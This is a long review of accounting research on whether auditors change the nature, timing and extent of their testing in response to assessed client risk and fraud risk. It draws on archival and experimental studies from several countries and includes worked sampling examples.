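| Errors found | 5.8 | 8.6 | 0.330 |
| Materiality level, share of assets | 0.45% | 0.27% | 0.023 |
| Recording threshold, share of assets | 0.32% | 0.07% | 0.043 |
| Share of errors (by value) corrected | 97% | 80% | 0.015 |

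Higher-risk clients got 42% more hours on average, but most of this gap came from client size. Of the 37 higher-risk clients, 23 were large, compared with only 25 of the 60 lower-risk ones. The gap was 3% among large clients and 6% among small ones.

Luo's regression allows for size, differences between firms and reliance on the client's controls. Its estimate works out at about 30% more hours for a higher-risk client of median size than for a lower-risk one of the same size. The estimate is based on only 69 clients and has a p-value of 0.168, with a margin of error from about 10% fewer hours to almost 90% more. The thesis therefore fails to find an increase in total hours, but it can't rule out a large one.

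The regression does show a significant increase in junior hours, of about 80% for the same median client, while senior hours stay almost the same. Luo suggests that the teams did more routine, repetitive work on riskier clients. This partly responds to the risk, but professional standards call for more skilled people where the risk is higher. Extra junior hours also help little if the errors at a riskier client are harder to recognise.

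The procedures differed little between higher- and lower-risk clients. Luo asked for the five control tests and the five substantive tests that took the most time for sales and receivables, and again for inventory. Of 20 comparisons, covering ten types of procedure in each area, three were significant even at the lenient 10% level, and about two would be expected by chance. The number of substantive tests on receivables was slightly lower at the riskier clients, 4.0 compared with 4.4.

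That count is a poor measure, however, because the questionnaire recorded at most five tests, so a sixth would not show up in the data. The types of procedure are also broad, so a team that sent confirmations to different customers, or examined stronger documents, would appear to have done the same work.

### Lower thresholds without clearly more testing

The Chinese auditors did respond to risk in how they treated the errors they found. Auditors list an error in the working papers if it exceeds a recording threshold, and require the client to correct it if it exceeds the materiality level, which is usually higher. Both thresholds were lower for riskier clients. For a company with assets of 100 million yuan, the averages imply a materiality level of 270,000 yuan at higher risk, compared with 450,000 at lower risk, and a recording threshold of 70,000 yuan, compared with 320,000.

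Client size exaggerates these gaps too, because auditors set lower thresholds, as a share of assets, for large clients. When Luo accounted for both size and risk, the difference in materiality remained significant (p = 0.015), but the evidence for a difference in the recording threshold became weaker (p = 0.084).

A lower threshold makes the auditor stricter about known errors. If the team finds a sale overstated by 100,000 yuan, it puts the error on the list at the riskier client but not at the safer one. But the threshold has no effect on an overstated sale that nobody examined. In the audit risk model, detection risk falls only if the tests become more likely to find errors.

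The error counts do not clearly show that the tests improved. Auditors found somewhat more errors at riskier clients, but the difference was not significant, and the total value of the errors relative to assets was similar. A lower recording threshold should increase the number of recorded errors even if the tests stay the same, because it includes errors that the auditor would otherwise have left out as too small.

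Riskier clients also corrected a smaller share of the errors by value, 80% compared with 97% for less risky clients. Luo thinks this justifies the lower thresholds, because a client that resists corrections needs a stricter auditor. The thresholds may also have widened the gap, because clients have less reason to correct the minor errors that a low threshold adds to the list. But minor errors make up little of the total value, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

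A lower materiality level should also lead to more testing, because finding smaller errors takes a larger sample. In the worked example, the tolerable error was 5% of the balance and account B needed 28 items. The Chinese materiality levels were 40% lower at riskier clients. If the tolerable error falls by the same proportion, to 3%, account B needs 47 items even before the auditor allows for its higher risk. An auditor who lowers the materiality level but still tests 28 items is testing too few to find the smaller errors.

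## Studies in which testing did follow assessed risk

Some researchers with access to real audits have found a clearer response to risk than Mock and Wright did in America or Luo did in China. Several took the risk ratings from the working papers instead of asking auditors to supply them later. Others counted hours across the whole audit, whereas the earlier studies had mostly looked at the tests on one account.

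### Seventy-eight audits from one office

Blay and colleagues studied the revenue cycle, which covers sales and related accounts such as receivables. The firm's partners considered revenue riskier than most other areas, so a response to risk should be easy to see there. The office had mostly technology clients, and 66 of the 78 companies in the sample had publicly traded shares. All the audits took place before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that created the PCAOB and required annual audits of companies' internal controls.

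To measure the nature of testing, the researchers scored each test in the audit program for the independence of its evidence, from 1 for the client's own documents to 3 for evidence directly from an outsider, and averaged the scores. The mean was 1.67. They measured timing as the share of revenue-testing hours that fell at the year end, which averaged 83.5%, and extent as the share of all audit hours spent on revenue, which averaged 8.2%.

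The table gives the estimated effect of a one-step increase in a rating, from low to medium or from medium to high. The estimates allow for client size, the number of years the firm had audited the client, and the other two parts of the plan. The merged rating is inherent risk multiplied by control risk, so it runs from 1 to 9. Its row gives the effect of a one-point increase.

| Rating | Nature (score from 1 to 3) | Timing (percentage points) | Extent (percentage points) |
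|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk, on its own | +0.20 (p = 0.008) | +3.3 (p = 0.096) | +2.4 (p = 0.003) |
| Control risk, on its own | +0.03 (p = 0.76) | +1.0 (p = 0.66) | +3.9 (p < 0.0001) |
| Inherent risk, allowing for control risk | +0.21 (p = 0.007) | +3.4 (p = 0.11) | +0.8 (p = 0.31) |
| Control risk, allowing for inherent risk | −0.05 (p = 0.55) | −0.3 (p = 0.90) | +3.6 (p < 0.0001) |
| Merged rating | +0.01 (p = 0.72) | +0.5 (p = 0.47) | +1.0 (p < 0.0001) |

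Auditors collected more independent evidence where inherent risk was higher, and did more work where control risk was higher. Moving from low to high inherent risk raises the evidence score by about 0.4, equivalent to replacing one in five tests of the client's own documents with outside evidence. Moving from low to high control risk raises revenue's share of audit hours from about 6% to about 14%. These hours include tests of controls, which auditors have less reason to do when they don't intend to rely on the controls, so substantive testing may have increased even more.

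The evidence on timing is weaker. The teams already did more than four-fifths of the revenue work at year end, which left little room to move more of it there.

The models explain between 30% and 75% of the variation in the plans, compared with 12% to 19% for the models of levels in Japan. But most of that comes from the other variables. By a rough calculation from the published figures, inherent risk adds about 6 percentage points to the adjusted R² for nature and less than 1 point for timing, while control risk adds about 15 points for extent. The first two contributions are no better than the Japanese results, but the third is substantial for a single rating.

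The coefficients in the running text of the paper differ from those in its tables, and some results are significant in only one of the two. The tables are probably more reliable because their figures are consistent with one another. Both versions link inherent risk to the nature of testing and control risk to its extent, so these two findings are the most secure. For timing, the text reports a significant effect for each rating on its own, but the table shows none at the usual 5% level.

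### What a merged rating leaves out

American standards at the time let auditors combine inherent and control risk in a single rating. Blay and colleagues found that auditors reduced detection risk differently for each kind of risk, a difference that a combined rating could obscure. The audit risk model does not capture this difference, because detection risk in the model depends only on the product of the two risks, and the model does not specify how auditors should reduce it.

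A client with high inherent risk and low control risk has a merged rating of 3, and so does a client with low inherent risk and high control risk. According to the estimates in the table, auditors would gather evidence about half a point more independent at the first client and spend about 5.6 percentage points more of their hours on revenue at the second. Someone who saw only the merged ratings would expect the same audit at both.

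Merging the risk ratings loses the most explanatory power for the nature of testing. The merged rating explains none of the variation in it, although inherent risk alone clearly explains some. For the extent of testing, the merged rating does nearly as well as the separate ratings, with an adjusted R² of 64% compared with 67%.

This finding is limited in two ways. First, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.75, so few clients in the sample can have had one rating high and the other low. Second, the auditors on all 78 engagements had made separate ratings, so the comparison shows only that a researcher loses information by multiplying them. An auditor who made only one overall rating might still remember that the problem was with the controls.

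At least half the clients had low ratings for both risks, so the estimates depend on how auditors treated the rest.

### The honesty of the client's managers

Kizirian, Mayhew and Sneathen (2005), in *The Impact of Management Integrity on Audit Planning and Evidence*, used a Big 4 firm's working papers for 60 clients to examine a more specific judgment, the auditor's rating of how honest the client's managers were. When auditors doubted the managers' integrity, they rated the risk of error higher, collected more persuasive evidence, and adjusted the timing and extent of their tests.

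But most of these associations disappeared once the researchers allowed for errors found in the previous year's audit. This fits the studies from 1989 and 1993, in which past errors influenced test plans more than risk ratings did. An auditor who finds errors one year may trust the managers less the next, though, so some of the effect that the researchers attributed to past errors may reflect auditors' judgments of integrity.

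After controlling for past errors and the other risk ratings, the researchers still found that auditors collected stronger evidence at clients whose managers they distrusted. The auditors were also more likely to find errors at those clients. Perhaps less honest managers produced more errors, or the stronger evidence revealed errors that weaker evidence would have missed. Either way, the auditors' rating of managers' integrity seems to have contained useful information.

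Experiments on integrity have had conflicting results. In 2001, Beaulieu asked auditors to judge the integrity of a finance director and to recommend an amount of testing and a fee. Those who thought the director less honest rated inherent and control risk higher and recommended more testing. In *Establishing a baseline for assessing the frequency of auditors' comments* (2008), integrity ratings did not affect how 152 managers and 342 senior auditors from five large firms planned an audit. One difference is that Beaulieu's participants formed their own opinion of the director, while the other group received a rating from their firm. Auditors may act more readily on a risk they have noticed themselves.

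### Hours across a whole audit

O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein (1994) measured risk and effort for the whole engagement. Total hours and the mix of staff varied with inherent risk, but not with how far the auditors relied on the client's controls. The audit partner rated risk after the audit, using only two categories. Rating risk afterwards can exaggerate the link between risk and effort, because a partner who remembers a long, difficult audit may call the client risky for that reason. Using only two categories can understate the link, because a slightly risky client and a very risky one may get the same rating.

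Controls may have shown no effect because auditors have to test them before relying on them. If a team spends 80 hours testing controls and saves 80 hours of substantive tests, its total hours stay the same even though its approach has changed.

Daigle, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *The Influence Of Information Technology Control Activities On The Financial Statement Audit*, found that audits took more total hours when control risk was higher. They studied 60 biotechnology and high-technology clients of one Big 4 office. Among clients of similar size, one step up in control risk went with about 84% more hours, so an audit that took 695 hours, the sample median, would take nearly 1,300. The correlation between control risk and hours was only −0.08 before accounting for size, because larger clients had both better controls and much longer audits.

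This study also partly addresses the concern that auditors choose their risk ratings to justify a plan they already have. The firm had separate specialists rate the client's computer controls before the main team assessed control risk, so the main team could hardly have adjusted the specialists' ratings. Where the specialists rated the general controls (such as who could access the systems) one step stronger, the audit took about 25% fewer hours.

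Company size often complicates this research. Luo, citing Wright and Bedard (2000) among others, says that larger companies may need more or better testing because they are more complex. Adjusting badly for size can hide a real response to risk or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist.

The positive results from Big 4 working papers are also less independent than they seem. Kizirian and Sneathen worked on all three studies, and the papers with Blay and with Daigle describe very similar samples, each drawn at random from one office with technology clients and covering 1996 to 1999. Those two papers probably share many of the same files, so the agreement among all three studies may be little stronger as evidence than one good source of data.

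Bedard and Johnstone reported in 2004 that auditors planned more hours where they saw a higher risk that managers would manipulate earnings. Because these were planned hours, audits that unexpectedly ran over cannot explain the association. In later work they found that this response grew between 2001 and 2003. In that period the energy company Enron collapsed and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so auditors had several new reasons to take this risk seriously, and the timing alone does not show which of them strengthened the response.

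### More specialists, but not always more testing

In 2001, Johnstone and Bedard found that riskier clients got specialists and paid higher fees but did not get more audit hours. A specialist may well address a difficult risk better than another week of routine checking. A higher fee, however, compensates the firm for the chance of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, and it helps investors who rely on the accounts only if the firm spends it on better work.

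Elder and Allen (2003), in *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Auditor Risk Assessments and Sample Size Decisions*, examined how many items auditors tested, the quantity the worked example calculates from the audit risk model. They found a weaker link between risk ratings and sample sizes in 1999 than in 1994.

Changes in how large firms audited may be part of the reason. During the 1990s they moved towards business risk auditing, in which the team studies the client's business and its main threats, then plans its tests around them. Bell, Doogar and Solomon found that American audits in 2002 took about 10% fewer hours in total than audits roughly a decade earlier, while partners and managers worked about 40% more, with especially high effort on riskier clients. If firms had started to respond to risk with more of senior people's time, sample sizes would not reflect that response. However,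 even a thorough understanding of the client's business does not remove the need to check records such as invoices.

A more recent survey also found that staffing was the main response to risk. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (2020), Albring, Beasley and Watts surveyed 83 experienced auditors at 21 firms, each about a different recent audit. Only 41% had changed their overall approach because of the risks they identified. Beasley said teams more often changed the people on the audit than the procedures.

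Nearly all of the risks in the survey had come up in the previous year's audit, and the strategy had changed little since then. So the 59% who kept their approach were not necessarily ignoring the risks, but Beasley wondered whether auditors fall into a routine when a known risk has never caused trouble. Respondents also chose which risks to describe, and they may have preferred ones they had handled well.

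### Finland and Spain

Few archival studies of risk and audit effort have appeared since 2015. Two of them use data on actual hours, but the newest audits in them date from 2010, so they cannot show how auditors respond to risk today.

Niemi, Knechel and colleagues, in *Responsiveness of auditors to the audit risk standards*, compared 81 Finnish audits from 1996 with 59 from 2010. Between those years, Finland adopted international standards that put more emphasis on assessing the client's risks and responding to them. In 1996, auditors spent no more hours on clients with above-average inherent risk than on similar clients with lower risk. In 2010, they spent about 2.7 times as many hours on the higher-risk clients, although the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.071).

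Niemi and colleagues attribute the wider gap mainly to a 35% cut in hours for low-risk clients, but their estimates support this less than the paper suggests. Hours for high-risk clients rose by about 80%, a larger change, though the sample was too small to establish it (p = 0.158). The study is fairly good evidence that the gap grew, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth came from extra work on high-risk clients and how much from reduced work on low-risk ones. Only the extra work would make audits of high-risk clients safer.

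The same paper treats owner-managed companies as a high-risk group, because a newer standard on fraud called for auditors to be more sceptical of what managers tell them. Owner-managed companies got about 74% fewer hours than others in 1996 but only 13% fewer in 2010. The researchers read this as a stronger response to risk, but they say that, apart from fraud, auditors would generally consider such companies less risky. If so, the narrower gap means auditors had moved towards treating safer and riskier companies alike. A third measure, the client's share of receivables and inventories, had no clear connection with total hours in either year.

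The 1996 data came from four firms and the 2010 data from only one of them, so differences between firms could have been mistaken for a change over time. The main results were similar when the researchers used only data from the firm that appeared in both years.

*Audit Risk Management and Audit Effort in Small and Medium Audit Firms* (2024) covers 898 audits by small Spanish firms between 2001 and 2009. Spanish firms must report the hours they spend on each audit to a regulator, so the data do not depend on anyone's memory. Hours rose significantly with risk. Luo had found no clear increase in total hours at small Chinese firms, but had data for fewer than a ninth as many audits, so the two results may be compatible.

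Spanish auditors who had served a client for a long time, however, did not work more hours when controls were weak or managers had low integrity. The researchers suspect that familiarity made these auditors less sceptical. Experience could also make extra hours less necessary, because an auditor who has worked around a client's poor controls for ten years knows where the problems are. The hours alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Long-serving auditors also have the most old audit programs to copy, which may be another reason their hours did not increase.

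### Why the results differ

The link between assessed risk and testing is clearer in studies of whole audits than in studies of single accounts, partly because auditors agree more about how much work a client needs than about how to divide it. The auditors in Wright and Mock's experiment all had the same number of hours but divided them differently. Such differences affect the amount of testing on a single account but not the total hours.

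But a link between risk and total hours doesn't show where the extra hours go. Suppose a team spends 500 hours on a safe client and 1,000 on a risky one, and in both cases divides them equally among ten accounts. Comparing the clients would show a strong response to risk, even though the risky client's most dangerous account gets 100 hours, the same as its petty cash. The studies of hours are therefore good evidence that auditors spend more time on risky clients, but much weaker evidence that they spend the extra time on the riskier accounts.

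Another drawback of hours is that they measure effort rather than assurance. A client with poor controls often has untidy records, so each invoice takes longer to trace, and the audit can take twice as long without testing any more items. Counting sample items avoids this problem but misses a switch to better evidence, which is how the auditors in Blay's study responded to inherent risk.

Daigle and colleagues list six archival studies that found no link between control ratings and effort or fees, and six that found one. They suggest the results may conflict because the ratings in all of these studies came from surveys instead of the working papers. But if both groups used surveys, that cannot explain why their results differ. Ratings from the working papers may still be more accurate, which would strengthen the measured link.

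There is also no simple trend over time, and the choice of measure probably matters at least as much as the year. The link between assessed risk and sample sizes weakened between 1994 and 1999, the response to earnings manipulation grew between 2001 and 2003, and the gap in Finnish audit hours widened between 1996 and 2010. These changes could mean that auditors became less responsive in the late 1990s and recovered after the scandals, but the strong results from Big 4 working papers also come from the late 1990s.

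Allen and co-authors reviewed the research for the PCAOB in *Auditor Risk Assessment* (2006), when the regulator was reconsidering its risk assessment rules. They described the link between assessed risk and testing as positive but weak. The later studies of hours add evidence that the link is positive, particularly for whole audits. They give less reason to doubt that it is weak for individual accounts, where the main new evidence is the 78 files from a single office.

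## How auditors change their tests when fraud risk rises

Deliberate errors in a company's accounts are a harder test of whether auditors adapt, because the person responsible wants the auditor to miss them. A clerk who enters an invoice twice by mistake doesn't alter the paperwork, but a finance director who invents a sale can forge the invoice and the delivery note, and after a few audits will know which documents the auditors usually ask to see.

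The PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit* contains the text of SAS 82, the American fraud standard for audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 1997. It warns that auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic and have no special training in doing so. It also warns that a customer working with management may send the auditor a false confirmation, so a reply from such a customer is no better evidence than the company's own records.

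In the worked example, testing 56 items from account A left about a 6% chance of missing a material error, assuming the test caught every error in the items sampled. Suppose instead that 5% of the balance consists of invented sales, and that accomplices will confirm four-fifths of them. Confirmations can then expose only the remaining fifth, which is 1% of the balance. A team that sends 56 confirmations will miss the fraud about 57% of the time. If it sends 112, it will still miss the fraud about a third of the time, and it will need to send about 280 to get back to 6%. If accomplices will confirm all the invented sales, confirmations can't expose the fraud, however many the team sends.

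A different test may detect the fraud much more often with the same sample. If the team checks the deliveries with an independent carrier, and this exposes four-fifths of the invented sales, a test of 56 items will miss the fraud only about one time in ten.

*Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can also exploit risk-based testing by misstating the accounts that auditors are less likely to examine closely. A manager who knows the risk-adjusted plan would hide a $50,000 fraud in account B, where the tests would miss it about 25% of the time, compared with 6% in the other account. If auditors instead tested 42 items in each account, they would miss it about 12% of the time in either one.

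Uniform checking therefore has an advantage against someone who knows the plan, although it catches fewer honest errors. Surprise checks also help, and they don't require auditors to spread their testing evenly. SAS 82 suggests unannounced visits and cash counts, so that anyone planning a fraud can rely less on what the auditors did last year.

### Rating fraud risk separately

SAS 82 required auditors to assess the risk of fraud specifically and to consider that assessment when they designed their tests. It did not require them to grade the risk as high, medium or low. The responses it suggested included larger samples, but many were different kinds of tests. For example, an auditor worried about revenue could ask customers to confirm the terms of their contracts and the absence of side agreements, such as a secret right to return the goods. An auditor worried about inventory could look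 inside the boxes and check that a stack of goods was not hollow. The standard also allowed auditors to decide that their planned tests were sufficient.

In *The Effects of SAS No. 82 on Auditors' Attention to Fraud Risk* (Zimbelman, 1997), auditors who had to assess fraud risk separately paid more attention to signs of fraud and planned more hours, but they did not change the kind of tests they planned. The requirement seems to have made auditors more careful without making their plans much harder for a dishonest manager to anticipate. Bedard and Johnstone's later finding about planned hours and earnings manipulation is consistent with this.

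Auditors may choose larger samples over new tests partly because larger samples take less effort. Makkawi and Schick (2003), in *Are auditors sensitive enough to fraud?*, described a client with rising economic and industry risks to 48 auditors from one large firm and asked which tests they would perform. Makkawi and Schick explained the auditors' choices partly as a trade-off between effectiveness and efficiency. To enlarge a sample, the team changes one number in the audit program, and a junior already knows how to do the work. A new test takes time to design, and the supervisor may have to explain it to the client.

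### Checklists and standard programs in a real fraud case

Auditors can plan different kinds of tests that are no better at finding the fraud. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, therefore also judged the quality of the tests. They gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that had led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some auditors received a standard risk checklist with the categories from SAS 82, and some received a standard audit program. They compared each auditor's planned tests with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and asked how willing the auditor was to consult fraud experts.

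Neither tool helped:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard risk checklist | Lower ratings of fraud risk than without it |
| Standard audit program | Less effective planned tests; no greater willingness to consult |
| Higher rating of fraud risk | No association with better tests; greater willingness to consult |

Since the case involved a real fraud, the lower ratings were less accurate. A long checklist may reassure auditors because most of its answers will be "no", even at a dishonest company. In BYU's *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*, Zimbelman also complains that the checklists firms drew up after SAS 82 focused auditors too heavily on executives' attitudes and characters. These are poor signs to rely on because a manager who is committing fraud can be pleasant and cooperative.

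The more important result for test plans is that auditors who started with a ready-made standard program designed weaker tests for the fraud than those who started from nothing. This gives some reason to doubt that last year's program is a harmless starting point when the risk has changed.

Asare and Wright's finding of no association between ratings and the quality of tests is less certain. A study of 69 auditors would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, so the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

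Higher ratings did make auditors more willing to consult specialists, which could indirectly improve their tests. But this benefit depends on auditors giving honest ratings. *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (2008) warns that a rule requiring consultation can create incentives that bias risk assessments. For example, an auditor close to a deadline has a reason to avoid a rating that would bring in another department.

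### Larger samples at the wrong customers

Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011), in *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, looked more closely at what auditors do when they become worried about fraud. Audit seniors plan and supervise much of the detailed work. In the experiment, 54 seniors with an average of more than three years' experience modified the revenue tests for an invented client, according to Goizueta Business School's *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk?* (2012).

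The researchers modelled the client on another SEC case. The client had overstated its revenue by shipping distributors more goods than they needed and recording sales of goods it still held. The fraud involved only a small group of distributors, and the case contained enough clues for an auditor to suspect this particular scheme. Some seniors also learned that the client had a serious weakness, unrelated to the fraud, in its controls over recording revenue.

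Seniors who knew about the weakness rated fraud risk higher and made significantly more changes to the audit program. Most of the changes increased sample sizes indiscriminately, and few seniors aimed their samples or tests at specific risks. The informed seniors' programs were no more effective at uncovering the fraud and were less efficient, so Hammersley and colleagues rated them lower in quality.

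Targeting tests at suspicious transactions can reveal more than enlarging a random sample. Suppose a client has 200 distributors and five are involved in fraud. If the audit team picks 20 at random, it has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If it picks 40, the chance rises to 68%. A team that noticed unusually large orders just before the year end could pick those distributors directly and might reach all five with a handful of confirmation letters. It would also need to ask about return rights, because a distributor can truthfully confirm that it owes the money without mentioning an agreement that lets it return the goods in January.

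The experiment does not show that every increase in fraud risk makes plans worse. The additional warning pointed to a weakness unrelated to the fraud, and it may have distracted the seniors from better clues. They also worked alone, whereas on a real audit a partner or manager could have suggested better tests. The seniors did respond to risk, and a researcher who counted only changes to the audit program would have called their response strong.

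### What a single grade leaves out

Graham and Bedard (2003) found that audit plans followed specific risk factors more closely than the overall rating of fraud risk. This makes sense, because a planner who sees only a "high" rating does not know whether to test for invented customers, sales recorded a month early or stock that does not exist. The planner can do little except increase every sample.

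Simon's 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, separates the overall rating from red flags and specific fraud risks, which auditors often discuss alongside it. A red flag is a circumstance that makes fraud more likely, such as a large bonus for meeting an ambitious profit target. A specific fraud risk is a way in which managers may be committing fraud. The bonus gives managers a motive to inflate profit, but they could do so by inventing sales or by leaving out expenses, and auditors need different tests for each.

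Simon prompted some auditors to connect what they knew about a client with its managers' goals. For example, a company may have sharply raised its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for bad debts. Each fact could have an innocent explanation. But if managers also want to continue a run of profit increases, the auditor may suspect that they are selling to customers who cannot pay and hiding the likely losses. The auditor then knows to check the payment records of the customers whose limits went up.

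Auditors who received the prompt identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud, without listing more risks overall. Those who identified more relevant risks also chose more relevant tests, while those who listed more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant tests. Hammersley and colleagues likewise found that audit programs were better when seniors identified more risk factors related to the specific fraud. Neither association proves that naming the right risk produces the right test, because a skilled auditor is likely to be good at both. The prompt's effect is better evidence, but the direct improvement was in identifying risks.

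In an experiment by Mock, Srivastava and Wright (2017), 76 experienced auditors assessed clients where specific fraud risks were either present or absent. Auditors using the traditional audit risk model gave essentially the same rating in both conditions. Others used a model that covered managers' incentives, opportunities and attitudes, and they correctly distinguished low risks from high ones, but their planned tests were no more effective. For fraud, more accurate ratings do not seem to be enough to improve auditors' plans, though Waller's flat ratings had suggested they might be. Mock, Srivastava and Wright suspect that auditors lack the necessary experience and training.

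The way auditors divide the risk may still matter. Popova (2018), in *Integration of Fraud Risk in the Risk of Material Misstatement*, asked one group to assess inherent, control and fraud risk, and another to assess only the risk of error and the risk of fraud. Both groups were similarly sensitive to the level of risk, but the group that separated error from fraud responded to high fraud risk with more experienced staff and more tests from outside the standard program. Perhaps auditors think more about fraud when it is one of two categories rather than three. The result is more encouraging than Zimbelman's, although tests from outside the standard program are not necessarily effective.

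### Fraud responses in 202 audit files

Mock and Turner (2005) found a clearer response to fraud risk in real audits. They examined two years of files from 202 clients of three large firms after SAS 82 came out. Auditors had changed their plans in response to fraud risk at 20% of the clients in the first year and 31% in the second. The extent of testing, the staffing, and decisions to add or drop procedures were all statistically associated with the number and type of fraud risks in the file, and with overall client risk.

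SAS 82 may have contributed to this. It gave auditors a list of risk factors to consider, and the increase in the second year could mean they were getting used to it. But the study had no comparable files from before the standard, and the clients' risks may also have changed between the two years. SAS 82 cannot be the whole explanation, because Asare and Wright's auditors had a checklist based on the same standard and did worse with it.

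It also affected what the files contained, because auditors who identified fraud risk factors had to document both the factors and their response. A team that listed risk factors would have found it awkward to record no response, so some of the association between risks and responses may come from the documentation requirement. If teams began to document changes that they would previously have made without comment, the files would show a larger response even though the audits were the same.

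Mock and Turner also studied audit teams, whose managers and partners could correct a weak plan, while most of the experiments tested individuals. But the experiments by Asare and Wright and by Hammersley and colleagues used cases based on actual frauds, so the researchers could say which tests would have helped. Few of Mock and Turner's 202 real clients were probably committing a large fraud, and nobody can say whether the changed plans would have caught one.

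The results probably conflict because the studies measured different things. Mock and Turner recorded whether auditors changed the plan, whereas the experiments mostly measured whether the changes were any good. Mock and Turner would count a team that doubled its confirmations as responding to fraud risk, even if all the customers were part of the fraud and would confirm false balances. They would also count the seniors who enlarged their samples indiscriminately. The added and dropped procedures are better evidence that auditors chose different tests, but they may have included routine tests that had little to do with the fraud risks. The studies suggest that auditors do respond to fraud risk, but find it much easier to do more testing than to work out what they should do differently.

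### Attempts to produce better tests

Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) tested whether strategic reasoning and group brainstorming help auditors with a high-risk case. In strategic reasoning, auditors consider how a dishonest manager would anticipate their tests. The researchers judged the auditors' proposed changes to the audit plan against changes that fraud experts identified as effective. Each method led to more effective changes than auditors made without it, but using both was not significantly better than using one.

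This is some of the strongest evidence that auditors can adapt their tests to fraud, because the researchers measured effectiveness and compared auditors with and without help. But the details of the method matter. The American Accounting Association's *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, which summarises a review of studies from 2017 to 2023, stresses partner leadership and cooperation in brainstorming sessions. It also reports that structured brainstorming technology can worsen performance.

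Specific notes on fraud risks can also help. Hammersley, Bamber and Carpenter (2010) found that auditors who received more specific notes later rated fraud risk higher and asked for more evidence. But the specific notes had the opposite effect when the researchers reminded auditors of the risks just before the auditors examined the evidence. The researchers think the reminder made those particular risks seem less typical of fraud.

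Firms can also bring in fraud specialists. Boritz, Kochetova-Kozloski and Robinson compared specialists with ordinary auditors on a revenue audit. The specialists chose about as many tests from the standard program as the auditors did, and those tests were no more effective overall. The specialists also proposed more tests of their own, which were marginally more effective than the auditors' additional tests but generally less efficient.

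## Experiments on why last year's plan persists

In 1998, Mock, Wright and Srivastava offered three explanations for why test plans in real audit files changed so little and followed assessed risk so loosely. The first is that auditors are afraid to depart from standard audit programs because they may have to defend dropping a test to a manager or an inspector, whereas they only have to account for a few extra hours if they perform an unnecessary one. The second is that auditors find it hard to combine many separate risks into one tailored plan. If a client has 19 risk factors and each can rise, fall or stay the same, there are more than a billion combinations, and no firm can write down the right response to each. The third is that the audit risk model may not describe how auditors plan.

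In an experiment on this last possibility, Houston, Peters and Pratt (1999) showed audit partners and managers a case in which someone had discovered a material misstatement, and asked them to assess the risks and recommend an amount of work and a fee. When the misstatement was probably an honest error, the risks in the audit risk model explained the recommended work better than business risk, the danger that the client would cause the audit firm losses. When the misstatement was probably deliberate, business risk explained it better. So the model seems to describe planning for errors reasonably well, at least when the warning is as plain as a discovered misstatement, which is much harder to overlook than a rating that moves from low to medium.

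Low (2004) provides some evidence that tailoring tests to risks is difficult. Auditors who specialised in different industries planned the audit of a fictional bank, starting from a preliminary set of tests and a tight time budget. Knowledge of the industry improved their risk assessments, affected which tests they planned, and changed how closely their plans followed their assessments. This knowledge should have mattered less if auditors keep last year's plan only because they fear leaving something out.

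### Stale ratings and unused ratings

A plan can fall behind a client's risk in two ways. In the worked example, account B's sample should grow from 28 items to 42 after its controls collapse. The team may miss the collapse, copy last year's control risk rating, which is now stale, and test the 28 items that rating implies. Or the team may notice the collapse and raise the rating, but still test 28 items because that number is in last year's audit program, so the updated rating doesn't change the plan.

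The account gets too little testing in both cases, but the audit file looks different. When the rating is out of date, it agrees with the sample, so someone who compares the two will find nothing wrong. They will see a mismatch if the rating was updated but nobody acted on it. The weak link between ratings and plans in archival studies is therefore mainly evidence of ratings that auditors didn't act on. Out-of-date ratings could help explain why the Japanese risk ratings changed so much less than the clients did.

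### Forms already filled in with last year's ratings

When an audit team opens its risk assessment form, last year's ratings may already be in it. Those ratings are then a default, the option that takes effect unless someone chooses another. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) compared prefilled forms with blank ones in an experiment reported in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*. Ritter got the idea from working at the accounting firms Deloitte and PwC. Of the participating auditors, 22% had used only prefilled forms in their own work, 28% had used only blank ones, and the rest had used both.

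Auditors with prefilled forms were less accurate about risks that had changed. They kept last year's rating more often and worked faster. Bonner and colleagues found tentative signs that those who kept the ratings were looking for reasons to do so, and that those who worked fast were reading superficially. The forms still affected auditors with a stronger preference for accuracy, but to a lesser degree.

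Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with 111 staff auditors from several firms, who averaged about 14 months' experience. The auditors read about a client's current circumstances, rated 19 risk factors from 1 to 5, and recorded the evidence for each rating. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five were unchanged. About half the auditors received a form containing last year's ratings and evidence, and the others received a blank one. Everyone could open last year's form in a separate file, so both groups had the same information.

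About half of each group also received guidance intended to weaken the default. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it moved in the right direction for a changed risk or stayed identical to last year's for an unchanged one.

| Form | Changed risks rated correctly, out of 14 | Unchanged risks rated correctly, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.4 (53%) | 4.6 (91%) |
| Blank | 9.8 (70%) | 3.1 (63%) |
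| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.3 (66%) | 4.5 (90%) |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.1 (72%) | 3.9 (78%) |

Without the guidance, auditors with prefilled forms got about 2.4 fewer of the 14 changed risks right than auditors with blank forms, a difference that would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001). But auditors with blank forms still got about four wrong. The default therefore accounts for only a little over a third of the mistakes that auditors with prefilled forms made on these risks, and the rest were on risks that were hard to get right on any form.

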